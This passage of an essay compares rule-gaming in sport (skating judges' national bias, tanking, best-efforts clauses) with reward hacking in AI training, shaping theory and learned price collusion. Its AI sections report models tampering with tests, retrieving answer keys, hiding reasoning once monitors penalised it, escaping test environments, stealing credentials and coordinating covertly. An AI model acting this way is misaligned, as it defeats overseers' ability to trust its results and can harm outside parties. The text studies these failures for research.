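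Anonymity also prevented everyone else from checking the judges for bias. The economist Eric Zitzewitz had used the older, public marks to show that judges in winter sports scored athletes from their own countries higher than the other judges did. In ski jumping, judges compensated for a colleague's national bias. In figure skating, they seemed to trade votes and judge in blocs. Biased judges were less likely to be chosen to judge at the Olympics in ski jumping, but more likely in skating. Zitzewitz thought this was consistent with how each sport chose its judges, centrally in ski jumping and through national federations in skating.

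The reform made judges' marks anonymous, so Zitzewitz compared skaters' scores on panels with and without a judge from their own country. The benefit of having a compatriot on the panel, which includes both that judge's favouritism and any votes the judge had traded, had grown slightly. The ISU had changed several things at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of anonymity, but it does not support the idea that secrecy would reduce favouritism and vote trading. The ISU abandoned anonymous marks in 2016.

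Public marks let reporters identify the judge at the centre of a dispute at the 2026 Olympics. The French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points overall (Michigan Public, 2026). In the free dance, the second of the two parts, the French couple scored 135.64 and the Americans 134.67 (ISU, *Ice Dance*). The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, had the French couple ahead by nearly eight points. Of the other eight judges, five preferred the Americans and three preferred the French by slim margins, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that the Americans would have won gold without Dabouis's marks.

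In Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026), the ISU expressed "full confidence in the scores given" and said it had ways of limiting the effect of differences between judges. The main one is to drop the highest and lowest mark for each item and average the rest, which reduces one judge's influence without removing it. Suppose eight judges give a couple two marks of 9.25, four of 9.50 and two of 9.75. If the ninth judge also gives 9.50, the trimmed average is 9.50. If the ninth gives 10.00, the system drops it but counts a 9.75 that it would otherwise have dropped, so the average rises to 9.54. The free dance has three such marks for broader qualities, each counting double, so the same exaggeration on all three adds about 0.2 points. Marking the rivals down in the same way would bring the combined effect to about 0.4 points, compared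 with an actual free dance margin of 0.97.

Discarding more of the highest and lowest marks would not necessarily help. Zitzewitz concluded that figure skating already discarded too many and that this might encourage vote trading. A judge whose extreme marks have little effect on their own has more reason to look for an ally.

Dabouis's marks for one event cannot establish bias, because she may honestly have preferred the French couple's skating. A better test would compare her marks for French and foreign skaters with her fellow judges' marks over many competitions. In October the ISU was preparing to discuss whether to let skaters contest their marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). Appeals could correct some errors, but skaters would presumably contest only the marks that hurt them, and another person would still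 have to judge the performance.

### Written rules and best-efforts clauses

A best-efforts clause requires competitors to try to win and leaves officials to decide whether they did. The badminton federation used one to disqualify four pairs from the London Olympics.

People who prefer specific written rules value predictability. Athletes can read such a rule before they choose their tactics, and two officials are likely to apply it the same way. If a competitor finds a loophole, as Somerset did, the organiser should close it for everyone from a known date instead of punishing whoever found it.

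The drawback is that teams can use a loophole until the organiser closes it. In Australian football, a defender can put the ball over his own line, which concedes one point but gives his team possession. A 2006 rule let the defending side restart more quickly after such a score, and Kendall and Lenten believe this made the tactic more common. Hawthorn used it 11 times in the 2008 Grand Final and won. The next year the league banned it except when a defender is under immediate pressure, so even the written rule depends on umpires' judgement of what counts as pressure.

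Supporters of best-efforts clauses argue that no rule-maker can list every way of losing on purpose or foresee every situation that rewards it. The badminton federation could not redraw its bracket halfway through the Olympics, but the clause let it act at once. The duty is also clear to athletes, who know whether they are trying even if nobody else can be certain.

How fairly the clause works depends on the officials who apply it, and they can act only on what they see. The badminton players made their intent obvious, but investigators cleared Australia's basketball team, which had only rested key players. Australia may well have been innocent, but a team that did want to lose would learn to rest key players too, so enforcement that relies on visible misconduct mostly catches teams that hide their intent badly. Officials may also favour a compatriot, as skating judges do, or hesitate to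 remove a team that sells tickets.

A best-efforts clause is therefore a poor substitute for fixing a format that strongly rewards losing. Deterring a team that has a lot to gain takes a large expected penalty, which is difficult to achieve when intent is so hard to prove. The clause is more useful against blatant cases in a format that seldom rewards losing. The NBA now combines penalties with format changes. Its officials will find intent hardest to judge near the edge of the play-in, where a team that rests a tired star for two games in April may be losing on purpose or preparing for the play-offs.

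## Reward hacking in AI systems, and how far the comparison with athletes holds

Officials who punish tanking have to work out what a team intended. Intent is a stranger question for AI designers, because training can produce behaviour that looks like gaming in a system with no concept of rules.

In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program, sometimes a person or another model) scores a model's attempts at a task. The training algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, even when they scored well in a way the designers didn't intend.

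An exploit spreads fastest during training where honest work rarely succeeds. Suppose a coding model cheats in one attempt in 1,000 at a hard problem, and that cheating always passes the tests while honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the relative likelihood of each kind of attempt by its pass rate. The odds of cheating then rise fivefold per round, so cheating makes up 38 percent of attempts after four rounds and 76 percent after five. If honest attempts passed 95 percent of the time, cheating would still be at about 0.1 percent after five rounds.

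### From a boat race to coding tests

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case of reward hacking, an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. The points for targets acted as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to guide the agent towards finishing the race.

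The modern form of reward hacking appears in language models that write software. Developers give the model a programming task and reward it when its code passes automated tests, a proxy for working code. The model can also pass by finding a stored copy of the answer or interfering with the scoring program. AI researchers use "reward hacking" both for what the boat did and for tampering with tests after an instruction not to, but in sporting terms the first is gaming and the second is cheating.

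METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks METR eventually found it in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

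Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task that METR tested. METR ran the task 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of four added instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The model planned a hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, 70 percent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but hacking was common with every prompt.

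Newer AI models still cheat on tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested tried to cheat in hacking exercises. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the exercise's defined scope or broke an explicit rule. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

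AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Results from other comparisons conflict. Rogero cites one benchmark on which more capable models hacked less, and a report by Cursor, a maker of coding software, in which they generally hacked more. Cursor also had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding benchmark, and judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. The benchmark score alone would therefore greatly overstate the model's programming ability.

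Task difficulty seems to matter more consistently. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built a coding environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model tested still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits how training rewards models, since cheating adds the most reward where honest attempts fail, but models may also simply try other methods after exhausting legitimate ones.

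### When the habit spreads

Reward hacking in training can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of hacking in the kind of training it uses for its products. Rogero reports that learning to hack made a model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

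Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

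The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no evident grader and no reward for misbehaving. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no evidence that the model sabotaged research. Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment shows how much damage hacking can do rather than how often ordinary training causes it. Comparing the model before and after training also does not separate the effect of hacking from the effect of additional training in general. A second run with the loopholes closed would separate them.

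### Evidence of improvement

Some later models hack less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (the developer's test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on coding problems that had no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent of the time without any warning and 20 percent when told not to, compared with 45 percent and 37.5 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's rate, while telling o3 not to hack had almost no effect in METR's test, which used different tasks.

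OpenAI built a test after some of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Models can also recognise some tests and may behave differently in them.

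Making tasks harder to exploit helps too, though models often try other exploits. Rogero describes how the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked some of the actions its agents used to find answers online, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Football players may have done something similar in 1998, when the number of milder fouls rose after tackles from behind became a sending-off offence.

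### The formal definition of hackability

These experiments measure how often models hack particular rewards. A mathematical definition can instead address whether any imperfect proxy could be safe to optimise. The definition uses a policy, which is a complete description of how an agent acts in each situation, including any random choices.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, old and new, for which

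proxy(new) > proxy(old) and true reward(new) < true reward(old)

where each term is the expected total reward under that policy. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either of the rooms that count.

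Random choices break this second proxy, as a small extension of the example shows.

| Policy | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward: all three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the bedroom half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The second kind is useless for training. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole task:

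1. An unhackable proxy and the true reward must share a best policy and a worst policy. Otherwise, switching between their different favourites would raise one and lower the other.
2. The agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy the rest of the time. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily.
3. Any other policy has the same proxy score as one of these mixtures, say at λ = 0.7, and the same true reward as another, say at λ = 0.4.
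4. The mixture at λ = 0.55 then has a lower proxy score than the other policy but a higher true reward. Switching from the mixture to that policy is a hack.

The proxy resists gaming only if the two values of λ are equal for every policy, in which case it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

Restricting the available policies can change the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The robot that makes no random choices is an example. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to policies nearly free of randomness, does not guarantee such a proxy, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range of policies. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the negative result is more relevant to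 them, although the proof covers only a simplified kind of environment with finitely many states and actions.

The definition is as strict as the one for an incentive-compatible tournament, since a proxy fails if there is a single case against it, however unlikely. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition also counts a policy with a poor proxy score and excellent true results as a problem, even if training would never find that policy. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to learn how to solve climate change.

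*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition satisfied only by copies of the true reward is clearly too restrictive. It instead starts from a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to how people judge sports reforms. Three points for a win would fail the test if football became worse to watch than it was under two points, but not merely because some team wasted time.

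### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Neither definition explains why a proxy and an aim come apart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018:

- Regressional failure occurs because a proxy measures the aim with some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects lucky errors. If a developer keeps the best of 100 essays according to a grader, the winner probably owes part of its mark to the grader's mistakes.
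- Extremal failure occurs when the proxy follows the aim over the usual range but not beyond it. A high score in CoastRunners probably indicated a good race among human players, but the circling boat scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally.
- Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the aim. Working code passes its tests, but changing the tests does not make the code work.
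- Adversarial failure occurs when someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. A basketball team that loses on purpose looks more in need of a good draft pick than it is.

Sports organisers worry most about adversarial failure, because athletes know what the league rewards. AI designers may face the same problem, depending on what information their models have about the reward.

### Whether a model knows the rule

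Barbados's players scored an own goal because they had read the rules and worked out what it would gain them, but the CoastRunners boat could not reason this way. METR points out that it had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented, so it could not know that it was defeating the purpose of a race.

Even a sophisticated model can pick up a habit without reasoning about its reward. In 2026 OpenAI found that several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Rogero explains that the company had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and that the reward happened to be higher for answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train other models, which spread the habit. This process resembles natural selection more than Barbados's deliberate own goal.

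Other cases look more deliberate. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. This indicates o3 could recognise that the plan conflicted with the user's intention, but it does not show that a wish for a high score caused the hack.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the cause more directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a task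 they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Since the two copies differed only in the documents, a general habit of finishing tasks cannot explain the gap. The early version is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it more honest than before, perhaps just by mentioning honesty so often. Both versions came from an o3 training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. But in separate coding tests, where the documents were about harmless matters of style, o3 also sided with the grader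 more as training went on.

Models therefore range from the boat, which had no concept of its reward, to those that consider how they are scored, more like a team studying the league table. The same incentives apply to all of them, because training strengthens any behavior that scores well, for whatever reason. A coding model whose program passes every test gets no more from a pass-or-fail reward for making the code clearer or safer, just as a rugby team gets no further bonus point for tries after its fourth.

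The comparison with athletes does not hold when the rules change, because athletes adapt quickly, while a model may go on doing what an old reward taught it. Barbados would have had no reason to score an own goal if the organisers had dropped the double-goal rule the day before. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, yet on one task o3 often tried to read answers that METR had never provided. Gui calls similar behaviour in coding models a learned shortcut, acquired in training environments that did leak answers. To predict what such a model will do, a designer needs to know what it was rewarded for in the past as well as what it is rewarded for now. The present reward matters most for a model that seeks reward, as the late version of o3 did.

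### Norms, reputations and a stake in the sport

Athletes can face consequences for gaming the rules even when it is legal, as Somerset did. They also have colleagues, supporters and careers to think about, and many care about their sport. These restraints help explain why teams do not take every opportunity to exploit the scoring rules.

METR has some evidence that people who take its tests show the same restraint. It pays human testers more for better scores, so they could profit by cheating, but it knows of only one who hacked a task the way models do. The comparison is slightly unfair because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do that. Still, the contrast is striking, since one model hacked a particular task in every run.

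Developers try to give models something like a conscience by training them on descriptions of good character or on explicit rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether such training still works when cheating is rewarded. The researchers gave versions of a small open model either assigned rules or a set of values with reasons, then trained them on hackable coding tasks. They measured hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass. Character training did not prevent reward hacking. Larger models may retain their values better, and GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that other kinds of training can help, but a designer cannot assume that values learned earlier will persist when later training rewards violating them.

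Training a model on descriptions of its own behavior can also change that behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to hack but didn't demonstrate how. The models later hacked more or less depending on the documents, though Hu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. An athlete with a reputation for diving has a reason to stop, because referees will give him fewer free kicks, whereas a model trained on documents about its reputation for hacking may hack more.

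Findings that depend on human feelings or institutions are poor guides to AI training. Loss aversion may lead a football team to protect a draw and marathon runners to speed up to beat a round-number time they have set themselves, but a similar reward is not enough reason to expect either pattern in an AI system. A model also has no salary or medal to lose. When a best-efforts clause works, it does so because athletes understand the duty and fear disqualification.

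For sabotage and collusion, the comparison with athletes holds in some cases but not others. Lazear's calculation should apply to models that compete in the same environment, but not when the designer compares separate attempts that cannot affect one another.

AI systems, like sumo wrestlers, can also gain by colluding, but they may not enforce their bargains the same way. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models used an internal software system to pass messages and coordinate for more than two months during training, until the system crashed in July 2026. Within days of its repair, the models found another way to use it. Copies of one model may not need the assurances that wrestlers do, since they have all learned from the same rewards and are likely to respond in similar ways.

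Bad behaviour can spread from hacked tasks to other settings, and this also has no obvious counterpart in sport. A football club that wastes time when it is ahead learns something about protecting leads, whereas Qi and colleagues' model learned to exploit flawed environments and went on to attack outside organisations. An organiser can often judge a loophole by the harm it does in the contest itself, but an AI designer also has to consider what else a model might learn from exploiting it.

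### More trials, and a learner that designers can inspect

An exploit has to occur before training can reward it. If a tactic turns up by accident once in 10,000 attempts, it has less than a 4 percent chance of appearing in a league season of 380 matches, but it is almost certain to appear in a training run of 100,000 attempts. Training can then make the tactic more likely in later attempts, whereas a football club would have to notice it and persuade its players to use it.

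A rare loophole that a league could safely ignore may matter in training an AI model. Sevilla would have needed implausible foresight to exploit the Champions League's seeding clause, but a model can learn to exploit a loophole without foresight if it stumbles on the right combination of events often enough. Models that reason about the task can also work out an exploit, as Barbados did.

AI designers, however, can run experiments that no sports federation could. Balafoutas and colleagues could not rerun the 2009 judo championships with the old penalty, but Højmark and colleagues could copy a model, change one set of beliefs and compare the results. Designers can also stop a training run, return to an earlier version and correct the reward. The limits of before-and-after comparisons in sport are a reason to use these advantages, since a designer who changes several parts of a reward at once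 will learn as little about each as rugby's researchers did.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, whereas a referee has no comparable way to examine why a tired basketball player missed a shot. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

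Inspection is still far from complete. AISI found that, when asked, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that they often didn't mention it in their reasoning while working. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed in several security incidents.

Counts of detected hacks therefore need the same caution as counts of recorded fouls. METR checked the same set of runs by an earlier Claude model in two ways, by searching for suspiciously high scores and by using a second model as a monitor. Together the two methods found five hacks, of which the monitor caught four and the score search three. A developer who switched methods could see the recorded rate rise or fall by a quarter or more with no change in the model.

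Punishing detected hacks carries the same risk as punishing only blatant tanking. If a monitor lowers the reward whenever it finds a hack, training favours both honest attempts and hacks that the monitor misses. Rogero cites experiments in which developers penalised models for suspicious reasoning, and the models learned to hide the reasoning while continuing to hack. The comparison with sport holds here because the effect requires only that the penalty falls on some hacks and misses others, not that the model fears punishment.

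Developers can also tell a model during training that hacking the task is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model may still hack, but it is then following instructions instead of learning to defy them. Sport offers only a loose parallel in baseball, which came to accept the intentional walk while pitchers went on using it. Rogero reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, inoculation prompting limited the wider misbehaviour more successfully than the alternatives, although researchers do not fully understand why it works and later work has found gaps in the protection.

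## Designing training rewards with these failures in mind

Developers often add a bonus for progress because a reward for the final result alone comes too rarely. A football agent that starts by moving at random may play for a very long time before it scores, and until then it learns nothing from a reward for goals. An obvious remedy is to reward it for reaching the ball as well.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a simulated footballer that received a bonus for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of course notes from Brown University, explains that the rewards for touching the ball added up to more than the reward for scoring, so the agent never tried to score.

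Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal worth 1 after ten steps is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 at the start. Suppose the agent instead touches the ball every second step and gets 0.1 each time. Its total is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

Vibrating is therefore worth more than five times as much as scoring. The designer would have to cut the bonus below 0.018 per touch to make the goal worth more, or below 0.007 for a goal 100 steps away. Parr describes this kind of balancing as tricky in practice. Designers sometimes leave a very wide margin. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave a goal a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05 in its robots' reward.

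### Charging for lost progress

Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that needs no such balancing. The designer gives every state *s* (a complete description of the situation) a potential Φ(*s*), which is a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it falls back. Suppose the potential is 0.1 when the footballer is touching the ball and 0 when it is not. Touching the ball adds 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Letting go on the next step subtracts 0.1, or 0.099 after discounting, so the loop yields no net reward.

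The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the attempt ends in a state with zero potential, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀ whatever the agent did. They shift every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

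A policy is provably optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state, or at least a value that the agent's actions cannot affect.

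Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus of this type changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a bonus may be harmless in the designer's own environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

An agent can exploit a bonus for progress if there is no penalty for losing that progress. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on an earlier experiment in which they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

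Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, repeated this mistake on purpose. Their agent had to cross a small grid by finding the only gap in a wall or a strip of lava, and could see only the cells near it. One version of the reward gave the agent a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. By going back and forth between two cells, the agent could collect 0.118 every six actions, for a discounted total of about 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) = 2.0, roughly what it could get by going straight to the goal and collecting the bonus on the way. None of the 20 runs with this reward learned the task, while 17 of 20 did with the same measure of distance in potential-based form.

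The table gives the results for the lava task with the wider of two fields of view, with ten runs for each reward.

| Reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Potential based on the shortest open path | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Paid for approaching, never charged for retreating | 0% | 10 | 8% |

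The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns, which in these experiments depended on the choice of potential. A potential based on distance along the open path helped the agent find the gap, but one based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, brought no significant benefit. On the easier wall task with a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the better potential got stuck in loops, while every run with the goal reward alone succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain this.

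The theorem also does not make an agent safe while it is learning. In this experiment the potential rose from −1 at the start to zero at the goal. It also had to be zero in the lava, because falling in ended the attempt. An agent halfway to the goal by straight-line distance therefore got an immediate bonus of 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted bonuses over the whole attempt added up to the same total either way, so lava was never the best choice, but an untrained agent had yet to learn that. This probably explains why shaping led to more early deaths, which would matter a good deal for a robot learning outside a simulator.

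### Why a try bonus is different

Rugby's bonus point for scoring four tries is not potential-based, because a team keeps the point after the match. To satisfy the theorem, the league would have to award the point at the fourth try and take it back at the final whistle, which would give coaches no reason to change tactics. Potential-based shaping helps a beginner find behaviour that the main reward already favours, but the league wants experienced teams to pursue something that the old points did not reward.

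A developer has to know whether it is trying to guide learning or change the objective. If a coding model's reward ignores whether the code is readable, a potential-based bonus for readability may guide the model's early attempts, but the theorem implies that the best policy will still be one that the original reward favours. To make readability count, the developer must change the objective, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

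Developers can also withdraw a bonus gradually. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method called PIES, which reduces the bonus to zero during training so that the agent finishes on the original reward. But the bonus may still affect behaviour after it is gone, because habits can outlast the rewards that produced them, as when coding models search for leaked answers where none exist.

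A third option is to reward each step of progress only once. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes a football simulator that offers this kind of reward. The simulator divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal. The first time the agent's team has the ball in a region, it receives 0.1, up to a total of 1, the same as for a goal. If the team scores, it also receives the rewards for any regions it has not reached, so scoring from long range doesn't reduce its total.

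An agent cannot keep collecting checkpoint rewards by going in circles, but the rewards can still change what it prefers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes this of one-time bonuses in general. Suppose that in a single attack a team can either shoot from long range, which produces a goal four times in ten and otherwise loses the ball before the first region, or dribble through all ten regions and never score. A reward for goals alone favours the shot by 0.4 to 0. Adding checkpoint rewards makes a goal worth 2, so the shot is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the dribble, now favoured, is worth 1.0.

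The distortion shrinks as the agent improves. Any strategy that is certain to score at least once in a match earns the full checkpoint reward. Apart from discounting, the checkpoints therefore add 1 to the total reward of every such strategy and do not change how those strategies rank. Rugby's bonus for a fourth try is different because even the best teams do not score four tries in every match.

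The checkpoint reward also helped agents learn, as Kurach and colleagues intended. At the hardest of three levels, agents outscored the built-in opponent only with this reward and 500 million steps of training. The reward sped up two of the three learning methods tested and made little difference to the third. These results come from one simulator, but researchers still use the design. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an attacker a reward of up to 1 for ten checkpoints and another 1 for a goal.

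Kurach and colleagues let agents choose which defender to control, and the agents used this to hand their players back to the simulator's own program. No points system would have prevented this exploit, and the researchers removed the option. A football league can likewise change the points or what players may do.

### Rewards that depend on other attempts

Language models often train on relative scores. In group-relative training, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives credit equal to its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass a test worth 1 point and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt receives 0.75 and each failing one receives −0.25.

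If one of the passing attempts could make the other fail, its credit would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, which is the incentive in Lazear's model of sabotage. But attempts in group-relative training normally run in separate copies of the environment, so one attempt can't lower another's score, and training has no successful sabotage to reinforce. This follows from the model's mathematics, provided the attempts really are separate. Developers should check that they are, because shared software can connect runs, as it did when OpenAI's models passed one another messages.

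Group-relative credit has another effect that resembles a threshold bonus. If all eight attempts pass, each one's score equals the average, so none receives credit. When a model passes a test 95 percent of the time, this happens in about two groups out of three. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the model sometimes fails. If seven honest attempts at a very hard task fail and one attempt passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets credit of 0.875 and is the only one that training encourages.

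Sabotage becomes possible when agents share an environment. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) analyses training in which one agent's objective is to lower another's reward, a common way to look for weaknesses. In a simple game that rewards both players for cooperating, such an agent sabotages play whatever its partner does, even though this also lowers its own reward under the game's original rules. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model agents could influence how others learned through interaction alone, and could exploit opponents in competitive games.

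The robot footballers could foul their opponents, so their designers reduced a robot's reward if it moved in a way likely to interfere with an opponent less than a metre away. None of these projects tested whether agents did more damage when the reward for winning was higher. The sporting lesson that a wider prize gap leads to more sabotage is still an untested analogy for AI systems, though Lazear's model gives a good reason to expect it.

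### Learning agents that keep prices high

Agents in a shared environment may also help one another at someone else's expense. Applying the constant-sum test to their combined rewards shows whether they can gain by doing so.

In Google Research Football, the two teams cannot both gain by cooperating when the reward is 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, because their rewards always add up to zero. With the checkpoint reward, they can if both teams are learning. Each could let the other carry the ball through all ten regions, and both would gain 1. Kurach and colleagues trained their benchmark agents against a fixed program that received no reward, so this problem could not arise.

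Bahrpeyma describes a multi-agent version of the shaping theorem. Under its conditions, potential-based bonuses preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Such bonuses therefore can neither create a new collusive equilibrium nor remove an existing one. To remove one, the designer has to change the underlying rewards.

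Most recent experiments on collusion use simulated markets, where agents set prices and earn profits. Profits fail the constant-sum test because two sellers can both earn more if both charge more, at their customers' expense. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used group-relative training to teach small language models to set prices. They trained the models against different rivals, then had each trained model play against a copy of itself. In the table, a profit of 1 equals the profit at the competitive (Nash) equilibrium.

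| Rival during training | Profit against its own copy | Copy's response to a forced 10 percent price cut | Effect of the cut on the seller who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to 1 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A seller that repeats the model's last price | 1.50 | None | Gain |
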